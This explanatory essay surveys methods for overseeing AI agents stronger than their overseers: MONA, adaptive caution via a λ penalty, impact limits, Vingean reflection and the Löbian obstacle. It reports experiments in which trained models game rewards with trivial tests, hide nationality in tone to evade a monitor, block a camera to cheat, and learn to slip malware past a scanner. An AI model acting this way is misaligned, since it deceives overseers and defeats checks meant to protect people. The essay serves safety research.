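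In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Suppose, for illustration, that thorough tests and trivial ones both earn a reward of 0.1 in the first step, but the program then earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1.0 on trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 0.7 with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA uses only the first-step reward to train the model's test writing, and that is 0.1 either way, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy. In the actual experiment, the model with ordinary training earned more reward, but the MONA model wrote programs that did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

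In a second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while whether income exceeded expenses predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more positively for a Welsh applicant, whom the data favoured, than for an English one. The monitor detected almost none of this. The MONA model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

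The monitor seems to have mattered little. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward so that mentioning nationality earned a higher reward, but the model with ordinary training still hid the information in its tone.

In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and collect another reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original researchers' released data. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time and did the intended task 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9 percent of the time.

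That MONA agent had an ideal overseer, which Heath replaced with simple programs that learned from examples to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. The best version still produced no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The pilot was also small, mostly with one run per setting and about 1,500 training steps in the best case, compared with about a million in the original.

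The overseer also has to forecast an action's value without seeing its results. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval in the loan task on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the final decision. The model quickly learned to pass nationality to that copy through its tone. Better forecasters could cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market, for example, might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, leading the overseer to approve the trick without understanding it.

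MONA keeps an agent from learning some good plans as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues say that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn AlphaGo's move 37 with MONA, because people did not foresee the move's value. Similarly, an engine trained with the club player's approval would have no incentive to learn the rook sacrifice unless the player could see its purpose.

The agent can still become better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the result an expert would achieve from that point on, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert on average. In the chess example, the agent could consider every move and pick the one after which the club player would score best. That move would often be better than the player's own choice, but the agent would choose the sacrifice only if the player could make use of the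 attack.

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that only stores the expected answer to each test. The agent also still has a reason to make an action look better to the overseer than it is, so Turner's argument applies within each step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. Even then, they do not guarantee that MONA will prevent longer hacks, because an agent could begin one by accident if the hack's first step also earned a high reward.

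### Adjusting caution after each mistake

MONA changes how developers train an agent. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, leave the agent as it is and change which of its proposals take effect. Their method needs a safe default, such as doing nothing or asking for help. Several weaker overseers score each proposal and the default. The penalty for a proposal is the total difference between its scores and the default's scores, whether the overseers score it higher or lower. The system then chooses the proposal with the highest value of

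agent's own rating − λ × penalty

where λ sets how cautious the system is. A proposal that the overseers score much like the default goes through easily. One that they score very differently needs a high rating from the agent, and if λ is large enough the system always chooses the default.

After each decision, the system learns whether it did harm and adjusts λ:

new λ = λ + η × (harm − α)

Here harm is 1 if the decision did harm and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of harm the user is willing to accept, and η scales the adjustments to λ. With α at 5 percent and η at 0.3, a harmful decision raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless decisions to reverse the increase from one harmful decision, which pushes the rate of harm towards one in twenty. Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm ends up at or below α, even if someone chooses difficult situations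 on purpose.

The researchers tested this on 300 real software problems. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a minimal, a medium and a thorough solution. In about half the cases, they told Sonnet to hide a security weakness in the thorough solution. Ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, reviewed each solution. Each copy saw only four randomly chosen files from the project.

| Rule | Solutions with a hidden weakness | Problems solved | Solved by a random mixture with the same weakness rate |
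|---|---|---|---|
| Always minimal | 0% | 12.0% | |
| α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| α = 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| α = 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | |

The system kept the rate of hidden weaknesses close to its target. But the last column, which can be calculated from the first and last rows, suggests that the overseers' judgement contributed little. Ignoring the overseers and choosing the thorough solution for a random one in eleven problems, and the minimal one for the rest, would also accept a hidden weakness 5 percent of the time. This rule would solve about 13.5 percent of the problems, only two or three fewer out of 300 than the overseers' version. Adjusting λ can keep the rate of harm low even when the overseers can barely tell good solutions from bad ones, but the system then gives up most of the benefit of the stronger agent.

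The system gave up less reward in a text adventure in which players can win by unethical means. With a target of 15 percent, it committed avoidable violations at a rate of 12.7 percent, compared with 21.5 percent for an unrestricted agent, and earned about the same reward. Ethical choices in that game often happened to earn high rewards as well.

The guarantee depends on someone finding out afterwards which decisions did harm. In the software test, the researchers knew because they had ordered the weaknesses themselves. An evaluator who recognised only half of the harmful decisions would hold the observed rate at 5 percent while the true rate was about 10 percent. Overman and Bayati show that the method tolerates random errors in these observations if they cancel out, but overlooking harm always lowers the observed rate.

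The method also learns by allowing some harm. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this makes it less suitable for very rare catastrophes. If a single error could cause a loss of 1,000 units or more, an evaluator cannot wait for one to happen before becoming cautious.

### Limiting what a decision can affect

An evaluator can reduce the harm from an agent's errors without making them rarer. In the earlier example, reducing the harm of an error from 1,000 to 50 means the evaluator should accept instead of refuse, although the agent still errs 1 percent of the time and the evaluator sees no further ahead. Similarly, the city planners could switch off the traffic lights at one quiet junction instead of removing them at forty as proposed, and switch them back on if accidents increased.

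Farquhar and colleagues give similar examples. Engineers can let an agent that manages a data centre act freely within a safe range of settings, or stop an agent that uses a computer from permanently deleting files. Such limits work best where people know which actions are dangerous and there are few other ways to cause the same harm. An agent with broad access to a computer might be able to cause that harm in a way that nobody had blocked. Soares and Fallenstein expect this to make a superintelligent agent hard to contain if it has a reason to escape, and would rather design agents without one.

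A monitor that blocks dangerous actions can become less reliable if developers also use it in training. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by sending malicious software and a scanner that detects the software. If ordinary training penalises the agent whenever the scanner catches it, the agent may learn to compress the software so that the scanner no longer recognises it.

Researchers have also tried to limit side effects without listing forbidden actions. Attainable Utility Preservation, the method by Turner and others on which Overman and Bayati based their penalty, penalises an action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Suppose a cleaning robot could score 10 on the goal of displaying a vase if it did nothing now, and 0 if it knocked the vase over. Knocking it over would add 10 to the penalty, even if nobody had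 told the robot to protect vases. But the method also penalises large changes that people want, because it counts gains in ability as well as losses.

A limit on each decision does not limit their combined effect. An agent that may spend $100 at a time can spend $100,000 in a thousand purchases, and a series of small changes to a network may open a security hole that no single change would. An evaluator therefore also needs a limit on the combined effect, which is harder to set without understanding how the agent's decisions fit together.

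Agents may face the same problem with programs they create. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an imaginary agent, Emmy, whose reasoning may produce other goal-seeking programs. She has to avoid creating intelligent ones or find a way to keep them weak, contained or fully aligned with her goals.

### Judging the design instead of the decisions

If Emmy creates a program smarter than herself, Vinge's principle means she cannot approve it by checking what it will do in every situation. She has to reason about its design instead, and how to do so is the problem of Vingean reflection.

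Arbital describes the solution in logical terms, which is that the successor's actions should appear only inside quantifiers, phrases such as "for every action". The evaluator does not try to prove that the successor will do one thing in one situation and another thing in the next. It tries to prove a general statement:

for every situation *s* and every action *a*, if the agent does *a* in *s*, then *a* is safe in *s*

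Suppose the last few lines of a chess engine's code check the chosen move against a list of legal moves and, if it isn't there, output the first move on the list instead. A programmer can prove from those lines that the engine will never output an illegal move, without predicting any of its moves or understanding how it chooses them. Making the engine stronger would not affect the proof.

More useful properties are much harder to prove. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an AI general. Engineers might use existing methods to verify that the drone follows certain rules of engagement, but a general running an entire war has far more freedom to act and find unexpected strategies. A short check at the end of the general's program could not establish that its orders were wise.

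### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that relies on proofs faces a further problem when it has to approve a successor that also relies on proofs. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes this as the question of how an agent can trust its successors, and their successors, to keep goals similar to its own.

Suppose agent A acts only after proving in a formal system, T, that the action is safe. A is considering building agent B, which thinks faster but follows the same rule, also using T. A does not know what B will do, but it knows that B will first prove in T that each action is safe. To approve B, A still has to prove that any action T proves safe really is safe.

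A cannot do this within T. Löb's theorem applies to any formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic:

if T proves "if T proves *P*, then *P* is true", then T proves *P*

A system that proved its own proofs trustworthy for every statement *P* would therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1, which would make its proofs worthless. So A cannot approve even an exact copy of itself this way. It may be able to approve a successor with a weaker system, but that successor could then approve only one with a still weaker system. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

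A's inability to prove that B is safe does not show that B is unsafe. If T is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then everything B does is safe. A person outside the system can assume that T is sound, as mathematicians in effect do when they accept a proof. The assumption might be wrong, but it is often much better supported than a guess about what a stronger agent will do.

Researchers have looked for ways round the obstacle. *Working through a small tiling result*, from May 2025, considers bots that count as good if they take a piece of chocolate and allow only good successors. Formalising this rule in the obvious way produces a system that proves a falsehood. The post suggests that the problem comes from using a proof of fixed length to guarantee future proofs of any length, and proposes proving something about each new successor as it appears. Soares and Fallenstein mention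 partial solutions and attempts to replace proof with probability, but report that many of the same obstacles arise in early versions of probabilistic logic.

### What undecidability rules out

Rice's theorem seems to support a broader pessimism, because it rules out a general method for predicting what programs do. To prove a simple case, suppose a perfect checker could read any program and determine whether it will ever press a red button. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, presses the button if the checker's answer is "never", and otherwise stops without pressing it. The checker's answer about this program will be wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

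People can still prove that particular programs are safe, as the programmer did for the chess engine. Developers can also choose designs that allow such proofs, and regulators can refuse designs that don't. If a program has a finite set of inputs and always stops within a fixed number of steps, its safety is decidable in principle because someone could run it on every input, although for a task like chess that could take longer than the age of the universe.

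A checker that is allowed to answer "don't know" can also avoid approving any dangerous program. It must then fail to approve some programs that would never press the button, because otherwise it could be used to build a perfect checker. Similarly, a regulator who accepted only agents with a proof of safety would have to reject some safe ones, however good the regulator's methods became.

For open-ended work, deciding what to prove may be even harder. Without an exact rule for good traffic policy, the planners could not state what their agent's developer would have to prove, and no amount of skill at writing proofs would change that.
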